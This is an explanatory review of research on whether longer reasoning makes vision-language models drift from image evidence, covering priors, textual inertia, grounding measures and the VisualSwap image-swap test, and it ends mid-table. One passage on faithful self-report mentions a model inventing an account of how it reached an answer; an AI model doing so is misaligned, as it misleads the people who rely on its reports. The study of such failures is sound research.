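# Does longer reasoning pull AI models away from the evidence they are given?

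## What does it mean for reasoning to drift from the evidence?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. This helps with mathematics, science and programming. Since 2025, a growing number of researchers have asked whether writing at length also makes a model rely less on the picture, document or tool result it was given.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible example of drift. Given a photograph of an untied shoe, the reasoning model OpenVLThinker writes a long chain of reasoning and concludes that the shoe is already tied. Another model, Ocean-R1, writes a shorter chain and picks up the visual detail. Shoes in photographs are usually tied, so OpenVLThinker's answer would be right for most such pictures but is wrong for this one. Liu and colleagues blame the redundant reasoning. They may be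 right, but the two models also differ in their training, and OpenVLThinker may have misread the laces at the start. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what information the model has as it writes and what else could have produced its answer.

### What the model reads and writes

A language model processes text as tokens, each about as long as a word or part of one. A vision-language model also accepts images, which an encoder turns into visual tokens. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the visual tokens and the tokens of the question form one sequence, and the model adds its output to that sequence one token at a time. The context is everything the model can read at a given moment: the prompt, images, documents, tool results and its own text so far. The evidence is the part of the context that comes from outside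 the model and determines the right answer. In the shoe example, it is the patch of the image with the laces.

The model reads its context through attention. Before it produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to the next step. It does this many times, in parallel "heads" and successive "layers". Each time, the weights add up to one, so more weight for one token means less for the others. A long reasoning chain adds thousands of tokens that take a share of this weight. *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) points out that the image, by contrast, enters once and does not change.

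A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. People first got chat models to produce one by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 produce one without being asked. Their developers take an ordinary chat model and train it further with worked solutions, reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that reach the right answer), or both. The architecture mostly stays the same, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

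A reasoning budget is a setting or instruction that controls how much of this text a model writes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, originally defined it as a maximum number of tokens and warned that Claude might not use them all. Newer Claude models take an effort level instead, from "low" to "max", and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the model itself determines whether to think and how much. A higher budget or effort level therefore doesn't guarantee more reasoning.

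A prior is what a model expects from training before it looks at the evidence, also called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters. A model that assumes chickens have two legs, for example, will nearly always be right. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that suppressing the prior can remove a useful inference when an image is ambiguous. Priors can also conflict with text. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) study prompts that state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask what the capital is. A model should trust its context over its prior when the context reports last month's football final, but not when someone has planted a falsehood there.

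An answer is grounded when it depends on the supplied evidence, so that changing the evidence changes the answer. Strictly speaking, drift is the loss of that dependence as the reasoning gets longer, so a model whose answer never depended on the evidence has not drifted.

### What takes the place of the evidence

When the evidence no longer determines a model's answer, something else does. There are three main candidates, which papers often lump together under a name like "language priors".

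The most obvious way for reasoning to drift from the evidence is toward the model's prior knowledge. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of images that differ in one countable feature, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. A model that answers "two" both times has probably fallen back on what it knows about rabbits. In the strict sense, "reliance on priors" refers only to this use of prior knowledge in place of the evidence.

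The model's own earlier text can also compete with the evidence. In *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe "textual inertia", in which a model tends to continue from a false statement in its reasoning even when the video it was given shows otherwise. The false statement can come from a prior, a misreading or, in these experiments, a sentence the researchers planted. When it comes from a prior, the two effects combine, because the prior supplies the error and inertia can keep the model reasoning from it. The planted errors also involve both effects, because the researchers chose, from several plausible false details, the one that the tested model rated most probable, so the error already fit the model's expectations.

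Reasoning can also drift towards irrelevant material in the context. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tell a model that it has an apple and an orange, insert up to five irrelevant probability statements or snippets of Python code, and ask how many fruits it has. A model that works the stray numbers into its answer is relying too heavily on its context, not recalling something about fruit. The distraction can also be part of an image. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) draw their own grids in which a single cell breaks the pattern. A model that reports the count suggested by the neighbouring cells is using the wrong part of the image.

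These distinctions are easy to lose. The user's instruction is part of the context, so attending to it is different from remembering something, but Liu and colleagues interpret a shift of attention from the image to the instruction as heavier reliance on language priors. The distinction also matters for remedies. Deleting a wrong sentence from the reasoning chain may help against textual inertia, but it does not remove a distractor from the prompt.

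### Four ways to measure grounding

One measure of drift is the number of claims in a model's output that the evidence does not support. "Hallucination" in its narrow sense means such a claim, though many authors use the word for any factual error. For image descriptions, a standard score called CHAIR measures how often the text mentions objects that are not in the picture. A model can score well on CHAIR by saying very little, so Lan and colleagues also report coverage, which measures how much of the image's annotated content the description mentions. Longer descriptions have the opposite problem, because they have more room for mistakes. The count also does not show why the model made an unsupported claim. The label "hallucination" can also be loose. In the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o grades open-ended answers to visual questions from 0 to 6, and every answer below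 3 counts as a hallucination, including simple counting errors.

Accuracy on questions that need the evidence is simpler to score, but a model can answer correctly without using the evidence. On the ordinary rabbit, it would give the same number whether it looked or remembered. Lan and colleagues deleted three quarters of the visual tokens at random before asking models whether a given object was in the picture, and two of the models lost only about 3% in accuracy. The remaining tokens may have held the same information as the deleted ones, a rough impression of the scene may have been enough, or the models may have relied on priors. Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because a model can read a diagram correctly and then make a mistake in the algebra.

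A counterfactual test directly measures whether a model's answer depends on the evidence. The researcher changes the evidence so that the right answer changes, then checks whether the model's answer changes to match. Alzahrani and colleagues sort answers about edited images into correct answers, biased answers that give the usual count, and other errors. This helps distinguish a model that recalls the usual count from one that cannot count. Such tests need controls. Vo and colleagues first check that the models recognise the unedited subject and count it correctly, because knowledge that a model lacks cannot mislead it. Alzahrani and colleagues showed both versions to people to check that the edited images were no harder to see. Fouilhé and colleagues show why controls matter. On some kinds of fact, small models seemed to favour the context over their memory, but they had never learned the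 fact.

Even a well-controlled counterfactual test has limits. If it scores only final answers, it misses cases where the model's preference for an answer weakens but doesn't reverse. Lan and colleagues therefore also track a margin, the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no", which can shrink considerably before the answer flips. Results can also depend on wording. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, rephrasing a question could shift a model's reliance on memory by tens of percentage points. Finally, when a model gives the usual answer about an edited image, that answer doesn't fully identify what competed with the image. After a long chain of reasoning, "two ears" may come straight from the prior or from a sentence the model wrote forty lines earlier.

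Attention share is measured inside the model, unlike the other measures. It is the fraction of attention weight that falls on a given part of the context at one step. Raghu and Pandev average the weights over the heads and over six layers, chosen around the layer that best picks out the relevant region. They then add up the weights on all visual tokens, or only on those inside boxes that annotators drew around the evidence. Repeating this at several points gives a curve over the whole chain, which scores on final answers can't provide.

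However, the share of attention a model gives to the evidence cannot show whether it uses that evidence. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes models that answer wrongly even though their deeper layers attend to the right region of the image. Conversely, a model that has already written down "four people" can finish its sum without looking at the photograph again. Researchers were debating whether attention explains a model's output before reasoning models existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention patterns could yield equivalent predictions in the language-processing networks of the time, and concluded that attention weights do not explain the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what one requires of an explanation, and that the alternative patterns did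 poorly on a further diagnostic. A falling attention share is best treated as a clue to be checked with a behavioural test.

### Which comparison isolates length

Each of these measures needs a point of comparison. Liu and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. This kind of comparison shows the effect of the whole conversion, but it cannot separate out the effect of length, because the reasoning models were also trained with new data and new rewards.

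Switching reasoning on and off within one model keeps the parameters fixed. This option is becoming rarer. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as rejecting requests to disable reasoning, and the *Adaptive thinking* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the same of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The switch can also change more than the reasoning. To stop DeepSeek-R1 from reasoning, Gema and colleagues had to give it an empty reasoning section, for which its training may have prepared it badly. Alzahrani and colleagues ran open models with reasoning off by always taking the likeliest next token, but used each model's default sampling settings with reasoning on. Finally, the switch only compares some reasoning with none, so it can't show whether later tokens in a long chain of reasoning do harm that earlier ones did not.

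Only a comparison of short and long chains from the same model isolates length. Liu and colleagues vary length by capping the number of tokens, appending the word "Wait" when the model stops so that it continues, or steering the model's internal state along the average difference between its states in long and short chains. A cap can cut off reasoning early, and the average difference between long and short chains may also reflect a difference between hard and easy questions. Gema and colleagues ask for a reasoning budget in the prompt. Because actual length followed the request only modestly, they plot accuracy against the number of tokens the model wrote.

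The alternative is to let models choose how long they reason, but then the main confound is question difficulty, because models reason longer on harder questions. Suppose a model writes about 500 tokens on an easy question and is right 90% of the time, and writes about 5,000 tokens on a hard question and is right 30% of the time. Pooling the results would make longer reasoning look harmful, even if length made no difference to accuracy on either question.

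Sampling each question several times deals with this. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, generate 16 chains per question. They subtract the question's average length from each chain's length, do the same for correctness, and correlate the results. They drop questions that the model always or never gets right, because correctness doesn't vary within them. Gema and colleagues take five answers per question, rank them from shortest to longest, and compare accuracy across the ranks. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rescales each chain's length by the average and spread of the correct chains' lengths for the same question, then analyzes easy, partly solvable and very hard questions separately.

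Even comparing chains for the same question doesn't settle whether length causes errors, because a model that makes a mistake may write more while trying to correct it. Feng and colleagues tested for this by editing abandoned attempts out of the chains. The evidence is more convincing when the same pattern appears both when researchers impose the length and when models choose it, but that pattern still concerns accuracy. To show drift, the same comparison has to use a measure of grounding, such as a counterfactual pair at each length.

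### Grounding and truthful self-report

Papers on documents and summaries often call a grounded answer "faithful". The same word also describes a chain of thought that truthfully reports how the model reached its answer, and Wang and colleagues warn that researchers confuse the two meanings. A response can easily be faithful in one sense but not the other. Vo and colleagues describe a shortcut in which a model asked to count the legs in a picture recognizes a chicken and infers that there must be two. The chain of thought may truthfully report that inference, but the answer isn't based on the legs shown in the picture. Another model might read the picture correctly but invent an explanation of how it reached its answer.

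The tests can judge the same behaviour in opposite ways. To check self-report, researchers may insert an error into a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the chain evidently mattered, and the survey by Wang and colleagues describes this as a sign of faithfulness. Zhu and colleagues make nearly the same intervention but count a changed answer as a failure, because a grounded model would have checked the video and rejected the inserted error.

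## Do models describe images less accurately when they reason longer?

Liu and colleagues tested eight reasoning models on five benchmarks where the answer depends mostly on looking at the picture (MMVP, MMEval-Pro, VMCBench, Bingo and MMHAL). All eight did worse overall than their Qwen2.5-VL base models. The gap appeared at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues attributed it to "the reasoning paradigm itself rather than model size".

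That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. Results at two small sizes are weak evidence about large models, and the difference in training could also be responsible. On four of the benchmarks, the base models scored highest, followed by reasoning models trained only with reinforcement learning. Reasoning models that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, scored lowest. Both kinds of reasoning model write a chain of thought, so the presence of a chain alone can't explain the order. Liu and colleagues suspect that imitation leaves a model with rigid habits of reasoning.

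Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, found a similar drop on AMBER, a benchmark with more than 15,000 yes/no questions about which objects are in an image, what they look like and how they relate to each other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher than two reasoning models built on it, MM-Eureka (83.3% correct) and R1-OneVision (81.5%). The order of the two reasoning models fits the ranking above, since MM-Eureka had only reinforcement learning and R1-OneVision had both kinds of training. Liu and colleagues had tested the same three models, so the AMBER results extend the finding to new questions but not to new models.

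### Longer and shorter chains from the same model

To separate the effect of length from that of training, Liu and colleagues also varied how much each of five reasoning models wrote on six benchmarks. They capped the reasoning chains, extended them with "Wait", and steered the model's internal state.

At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Liu and colleagues sorted a model's responses to a benchmark into long and short chains and averaged the hidden states over the reasoning tokens in each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *d* for each layer:

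*d* = average state in long chains − average state in short chains

While the model writes, they add a multiple of this direction to its state at every layer:

steered state = original state + *α* × *d*

The factor *α* runs from −0.15 to 0.15. Positive values lengthen the chain and negative values shorten it.

As the reasoning chains grew longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell on both perception and reasoning. The peak came at different lengths for different tasks. Longer chains helped on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with images, while the models did best on the hallucination benchmark MMHalu with short or moderate ones. The curves cover chains of only up to 300 tokens for perception and 600 for reasoning, so accuracy on perception starts to fall within roughly 200 words of reasoning.

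Steering could produce a curve of this shape even if length had no effect. It disturbs the model more as *α* moves away from zero in either direction, so accuracy might peak near zero, where the model is closest to normal. Liu and colleagues report the same trend with their other methods, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In the Zerothink condition, at the left end of the curve, the model's output keeps its reasoning section but the section is empty. Accuracy on both perception and reasoning fell well below its level at normal lengths. This may mean that a model needs some reasoning even to perceive images accurately, but part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format. In *S1Arena-MM*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran newer open models with reasoning switched off, and again with reasoning switched on but an empty section. Neither setting produces any reasoning, yet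 Qwen3.8-27B and models from the Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma families were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with the empty section.

### A score for the trade-off

If perception and reasoning peak at different lengths, testing a model at one length can give a misleading picture of both. Liu and colleagues therefore devised RH-AUC, the area under a curve that relates reasoning to hallucination. They run a model at several lengths and record two accuracies at each: *R* on reasoning questions and *H* on perception questions, where a high *H* means few hallucinations. They rescale both so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and sort the points by *R*. Each pair of neighbouring points then adds this much to the area:

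(*R*₂ − *R*₁) × (*H*₁ + *H*₂) / 2

Suppose a model scores 40%, 50% and 60% on reasoning at 100, 200 and 400 tokens, and 60%, 62% and 52% on perception. After rescaling, *R* is 0, 0.5 and 1, and *H* is 0.8, 1 and 0. The step from 100 to 200 tokens adds 0.5 × 1.8 / 2 = 0.45, and the step from 200 to 400 adds 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.25, so the RH-AUC is 0.70.

Now take another model with the same reasoning scores but perception scores of 60%, 62% and 61%. It matches the previous model at the two shorter lengths and beats it by nine points at the longest. But its rescaled *H* is 0, 1 and 0.5, which gives an RH-AUC of only 0.625. When each model is rescaled by its own range, as in this example, RH-AUC reflects the shape of the trade-off but not its size, so a drop of one point can count as much as a drop of ten.

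Liu and colleagues computed the score on RH-Bench, a set of 1,000 questions that they assembled from existing benchmarks, half on reasoning and half on perception. These are seven of the nine models in their results:

| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Tokens per perception question | Reasoning accuracy | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 90 | 51.8% | 0.63 |
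| MM-R1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 60.3% | 140 | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 188 | 48.9% | 0.54 |
| Ocean-R1-3B | Reinforcement learning | 52.8% | 131 | 45.6% | 0.53 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.3% | 110 | 50.4% | 0.52 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 55.7% | 163 | 44.2% | 0.46 |
| LLM-R1-3B | Reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 122 | 43.8% | 0.46 |

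The larger Ocean-R1 does better than the smaller one on every measure, which fits the finding that larger models generally balance the two abilities better. But RH-AUC is a poor guide to perception accuracy. ThinkLite-VL has the highest perception accuracy of all nine models, four points above OpenVLThinker, but a lower RH-AUC than OpenVLThinker. R1-OneVision and LLM-R1 both have an RH-AUC of 0.46, although their perception accuracies differ by seven points.

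Among the 7-billion-parameter models in the table, the two with supervised fine-tuning write the longest reasoning chains about perception questions and have the lowest perception accuracy. Either the extra text or the fine-tuning could be responsible for the lower accuracy. Of those two models, OpenVLThinker writes more and is more accurate.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that the type of training data matters more than the amount. R1-OneVision was trained on about 157,000 examples and MM-R1 on only 6,000, all of them mathematical, yet MM-R1 has the better balance. The researchers acknowledge that this conclusion comes from comparing published models, which differ in many ways, and not from retraining one model on different data.

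### How errors in the chain reach the answer

Liu and colleagues describe two patterns of error in long reasoning chains. In one, the model misreads the image, for example by counting four people as three. In the other, it picks up some of the visual evidence early on but then reasons towards what is usually true. Only the second is drift in the strict sense, but both put a false statement in the chain, which can carry over into the answer.

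Fang and colleagues tested whether errors in the chain of thought carry over to the final description. They had MM-Eureka and R1-OneVision describe photographs, then used the CHAIR score to check the chain and the description separately for objects absent from the photograph. When the chain mentioned an absent object, most of the final descriptions mentioned one too, a higher rate than for the base model. When the chain mentioned none, the description almost never did. They take this as a reason to improve the chain itself, which their training method, C3PO, aims to do.

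They call this a causal analysis, but they only sorted chains that the models had already written. A cluttered or badly lit photograph makes mistakes more likely in both the chain and the description, so errors in the two would tend to occur together even if neither influenced the other. A causal test would be to replace a faulty chain with an accurate one for the same image and check whether the description improves. Zhu and colleagues came closer to such a test by planting errors in reasoning about videos, and their results suggest that part of the link is causal.

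Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, asked which parts of a reasoning chain produce the errors. In R1-OneVision-7B, they found that hallucination rates in the reasoning and in the answer rise together, with a correlation above 0.96. They then divided the chains into segments and had GPT-5 label each one as normal or "divergent", and three graduate-level annotators checked the labels. By divergent thinking they mean reasoning by association, such as moving from a laid table to a family about to have breakfast, and then to a pot of coffee. Hallucination rates in divergent segments were about five times those in normal ones.

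This comparison is partly circular, because a segment that goes beyond the image is more likely both to be labelled "divergent" and to mention something that isn't there. An intervention that doesn't use the labels provides better evidence. Ma and colleagues use the internal state of each visual token to estimate how strongly that part of the image suggests a given word. From these estimates they compute the word's "visual entropy", a number between 0 and 1 that they interpret as the model's uncertainty about the image. When the entropy of the next word exceeds 0.5, their method treats the step as divergent and makes high-entropy words less likely. It does this by multiplying the probability of every candidate word by *e*^(−*αE*), where *E* is that word's entropy and *α* sets the strength of the penalty.

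They tried this at different points in the reasoning of another model, PixelReasoner-7B:

| Where the method intervenes | Descriptions with an absent object | Accuracy on MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 22.0% | 62.6% |
| Divergent steps only | 15.4% | 64.0% |
| Normal steps only | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| All reasoning steps | 16.1% | 61.4% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the divergent steps. This was partly expected, because the penalty is small for words with low entropy and so has little effect in normal steps. Still, correcting a limited part of the chain removed almost a third of the faulty descriptions without hurting mathematical reasoning, so the errors seem to be concentrated in the divergent steps.

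Ma and colleagues call divergent thinking a "unique cause" of hallucinations in reasoning models. To establish that, they would have to label long descriptions by ordinary models in the same way and find that divergent thinking does less harm there. Comparing kinds of step also doesn't show whether length matters. If divergent steps become more common as a model writes more, their finding could explain the falling half of the curve in Liu and colleagues. If the mix of steps stays constant, a longer chain has more chances for error, but each part is as reliable as in a shorter chain.

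### The same comparison without special training

The reasoning models in these studies have at most 7 billion parameters and mostly date from 2025. They write fewer than 200 tokens on average on the perception questions of RH-Bench. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) tested 13 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters that were trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason at length. Each model answered once directly and once after an instruction to think step by step, which avoided comparing models with different training.

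On RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding, thinking step by step lowered the accuracy of 12 of the 13 models by 1.4 to 14.4 points. On LogicVista, which tests logical reasoning with images, it raised the accuracy of 12 of the 13, in several cases by more than 10 points. Each model had the same parameters in both conditions, so training can't explain the difference. On HallusionBench, which combines perception with visual reasoning and is designed to provoke hallucinations, nine models improved and four got worse.

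Sammani and colleagues repeated the experiments with a limit of 300 tokens instead of 1,024. On WeMath, a mathematical benchmark, the lower limit reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by 11 points. On RealWorldQA, with plain step-by-step prompting, it changed the accuracy of six Qwen models by only −0.8 to +2.2 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had scored 4.3 points lower with reasoning than without it, and the 300-token limit recovered only about 0.1 points. Most of the loss in perception occurred within the first 300 tokens, although many reasoning chains about perception may have been shorter than that and so unaffected by the limit.

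The evidence that length itself does harm is stronger for more elaborate prompting. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B had to refine its answer in successive rounds, its accuracy on RealWorldQA fell from 69.7% to 49.7%, and the 300-token limit recovered half of the loss. Sammani and colleagues conclude that models "lose focus" when they get more computation than they need. Their results fit that description for repeated refinement, but with an ordinary chain of thought, the harm seems to come more from switching to written reasoning than from its length.

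The loss was smaller in GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer versions have since replaced. Thinking step by step lowered its score on coarse perception, the recognition of an image's general content, from 76.3% to 73.5%. But it raised the fine-grained perception score from 58.5% to 61.4% and left the RealWorldQA score unchanged at 73.6%. A more structured reasoning prompt improved all three scores. Plain step-by-step prompting raised the model's mathematics score by 30 points, so even this stronger model benefited from reasoning mostly outside perception. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that reasoning prompts brought Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 2 Flash little general gain on MMBench, where most questions call for recognition.

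### Models from late 2025 and 2026

Models trained to reason may handle images better than models that are only prompted to reason. Lin and colleagues tested 13 open models with a built-in thinking mode, several from 2026. All 13 became more accurate on images with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning.

Their test isolates the effect of length unusually well. The model writes one chain of reasoning per question, and the researchers cut it at 128, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and record the answer at each point, so question difficulty and random variation between chains can't affect the comparison. For the four models whose curves they plot, small token budgets could lower scores and larger ones raised them, which is close to the reverse of the curve in Liu and colleagues. DiffusionGemma lost more than 13 points at 128 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B scored 64.8% without reasoning and more than 69.7% with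 an average of about 400 tokens per question.

However, only three of the 40 image tasks count as basic perception. The others include moderating memes, reading documents and choosing moves in games, so an average gain could hide a loss in perception. Reasoning made little difference on video, where Lin and colleagues identify some of the hardest tasks. The best score for counting how often an action repeats rose from 28.6% to 30.2%. On yes/no questions about whether objects touch or vehicles are about to collide, no model scored above 58% at any reasoning budget, and random guessing would score 50%.

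On images, reasoning also made the probabilities of 10 of the 13 models less accurate, even though all 13 gave more correct answers. Lin and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which increases as the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers move away from the truth. The most likely explanation is that the models became more confident in the answers they still got wrong, as one would expect if their reasoning builds on a misreading of the image.

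Longer reasoning helps more clearly when a question requires many observations. *PerceptionComp* (2026) tests models on videos with questions that have several conditions, so a model has to keep track of who did what and when. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose steadily as its thinking budget increased from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. In this task, a model uses its reasoning to record what it has seen, and if it stops early, it has to answer before it has connected those observations.

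*Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of commercial models, uses 100 questions that professionals might answer from a chart, such as reading a child's height percentile from a growth curve. It includes only questions that at least one frontier model had failed, and each model attempted each question 20 times. Of the 12 models tested at both default and higher reasoning effort, 11 scored higher with more effort, and the median gain across all 12 was 4.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 39.5% to 45.0%, Claude Fable 5 from 29.5% to 34.8%, and GPT-5.4 from 14.1% to 29.6%. The exception, Grok 4.5, fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The models' reasoning can be far longer than any in the 2025 studies, with some models at maximum effort writing more than 20,000 tokens per attempt.

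This is good evidence against a general rule that more reasoning makes models worse at using images. It is weaker evidence about perception alone, because many of the questions also require calculation or professional knowledge, and extra reasoning could improve those parts without changing how well the models read the chart. Comparing default with high effort also doesn't show how the models would do with no reasoning.

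Garre and colleagues read the chains and found that longer reasoning often preserved a misread value. The model kept reasoning from the number without going back to the chart. In one task, every model found the largest flow into a sector of a diagram, missed three thinner flows beside it, and failed. Such an error begins when the model first reads the image, so the length of the chain did not cause it, but thousands of further tokens did not correct it.

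## When a model says it is checking the image again, does it look?

A misread value would do less harm if the model later went back to the image and corrected the error. Reasoning models often write that they are checking the image again. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) found remarks such as "wait" in 93% and 97% of the reasoning chains of two Qwen3-VL-Thinking models. But such a remark doesn't show that the model uses the image again. Shi and colleagues therefore built a counterfactual test, VisualSwap, which changes the image just before the model says it is checking it.

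### Changing the image behind the reasoning

The test has four steps:

1. The model receives an image and a question, and writes a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer.
2. The researchers replace the image with a nearly identical one that has a different right answer. The question and the chain stay in the context.
3. They add a line to the end of the chain, beginning "Wait, let me check the figure again", and the model continues from there.
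4. They mark the new answer against the second image. They compare the score with the model's accuracy when it sees the second image without any earlier reasoning.

In one example, the first image shows an angle of 60° and the second shows 50°. After saying it will check, the model still subtracts 60 from 180.

The researchers replace the first image with the second and run the whole context through the model again, so all that remains of the first image is what the model wrote about it. The model therefore can't detect the swap itself, only a mismatch between its reasoning and the second image.

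The test uses VS-Bench, a set of 800 image pairs drawn equally from four benchmarks. MathVista, MathVerse and MathVision mostly contain mathematical questions about diagrams and charts, and MMMU-Pro covers professional subjects. The second image in each pair is the published one, and annotators made the first by changing a decisive detail with Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro. They kept the resolution the same, so both images produce the same number of visual tokens. Five volunteers each compared the images in 50 pairs and found the decisive difference in every pair.

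All 15 open models became less accurate after the swap. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the second image alone, then accuracy after the swap, with the drop in points in brackets. The last two rows compare separately developed reasoning models with the Qwen model they build on.

| Model | Ordinary (Instruct) version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% → 46.6% (22.5) | 76.0% → 36.6% (39.4) |
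| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% → 61.8% (17.9) | 84.9% → 36.6% (48.3) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 70.5% → 49.6% (20.9) | 81.1% → 26.6% (54.5) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 81.1% → 61.3% (19.9) | 88.8% → 34.1% (54.6) |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 63.3% → 29.0% (34.3) | 79.9% → 19.6% (60.3) |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4% → 21.4% (27.0) | 69.8% → 27.4% (42.4) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B / OpenVLThinker-7B | 48.6% → 29.4% (19.3) | 50.4% → 28.6% (21.8) |
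| Qwen2.5-VL-7B / VL-Rethinker-7B | 48.6% → 29.4% (19.3) | 56.8% → 27.5% (29.3) |

Shi and colleagues' description of reasoning models as "nearly 3x more vulnerable" than ordinary ones holds for the three larger Qwen3-VL pairs, where the reasoning model's drop is 2.6 to 2.7 times as large. The drop is 1.6 to 1.8 times as large for Qwen3-VL-8B, ERNIE and Kimi, and OpenVLThinker does barely worse than its base model.

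They also conclude that larger models do no better. After the swap, the Qwen3-VL-Thinking models with 8 and 235 billion parameters have almost the same accuracy, and the larger one drops more mainly because it starts higher. But among the Instruct versions, the larger model ends up well ahead.

### Does the promise to check do anything?

The second image is about as hard as the first. When models answered questions about each image separately, their average accuracy on the two differed by at most 6.3 points. The wording of the added line doesn't explain the failure either, since Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking averaged 36.5% over ten versions of it.

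A remark about checking the image again might work differently when researchers insert it than when the model writes it unprompted, so Shi and colleagues also changed the image at points where the model had written one itself. The two Thinking models they tested did about as badly as before (35.2% and 35.3%). The Instruct models did worse than before, with the 8-billion-parameter version falling from 46.6% to 34.9%.

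*Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested the promise more directly by leaving it out. It reused the 800 pairs with 16 open models, several of them newer, and counted only pairs where a model could solve each image separately. In four Qwen3-VL models, it replaced the promise to check with "Let me continue the reasoning." The share of answers that fitted the new image changed by less than one point. However, each model had at most 256 tokens for its continuation, which leaves a reasoning model little room for a careful second look.

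Even when Shi and colleagues replaced the image with an unrelated one from another field, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking mentioned the mismatch or revised its answer accordingly in only 35.6% of cases.

### A request from the user

The same model does much better when the request to look again comes from a user. Shi and colleagues end the model's response after the first chain and add a new user message, "Check the image again and re-examine." The second image and the earlier reasoning are the same as before. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking reaches 85.4%, close to the 88.8% it scores with no earlier reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter version recovers to 67.5%, against 76.0% without earlier reasoning. Long, misleading text therefore doesn't prevent these models from reading the image. Shi and colleagues link the recovery to attention, which shifts towards the image more after a user's message than after the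 model's own remark.

The user's message might help by prompting the model to solve the problem again, or by hinting that the first answer was wrong. An empty user message raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking only from 34.1% to 37.9%. A warning about an "image hash mismatch", placed inside the model's own response, raised it to 47.8%, although such a warning strongly implies that the image has changed. The full recovery needed both a new turn and a meaningful request.

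The recovery also doesn't extend to every model. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Fan and colleagues added a user message telling the model to answer from the current image only, and found no reliable gain. When they repeated the question in a new turn, the share of answers that fitted the new image ranged from 22.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to 88.0% for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B. In this setting, larger models updated more often than smaller ones from the same family. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking repeated its old answer in only 7.0% of cases, and in most cases gave neither the old answer nor the one that fitted the new image.

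### Length, conclusions or content?

Shi and colleagues tested whether keeping more of the earlier reasoning misleads the model more. They kept the first 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the chain, then changed the image. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking fell from 88.8% with none of the chain to 67.5% with the first quarter, about 41% with three quarters and 34.1% with all of it. They conclude that longer chains produce stronger inertia.

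But a longer excerpt also contains more readings of the first image, more deductions from them and, at the end, a stated answer. A model that has written "the answer is B" may stay with B because it has already given that answer, however long the chain was.

The loss is 21 points over the first quarter of the chain and less than 7 over the last, so the final statement of the answer can't account for most of it. A conclusion reached earlier in the chain might still contribute. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) located the first candidate answer in chains from eight reasoning models working on text-only mathematics, and found that 17% to 48% of the tokens came after it, depending on the model. If reasoning about images is similar, the 50% and 75% excerpts will often contain an answer already, but the first quarter usually won't.

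Fan and colleagues varied the content of the chain more directly, by deleting sentences of different kinds. These are the averages over their 16 models:

| Earlier chain in the context | Answer fits new image | Answer fits old image |
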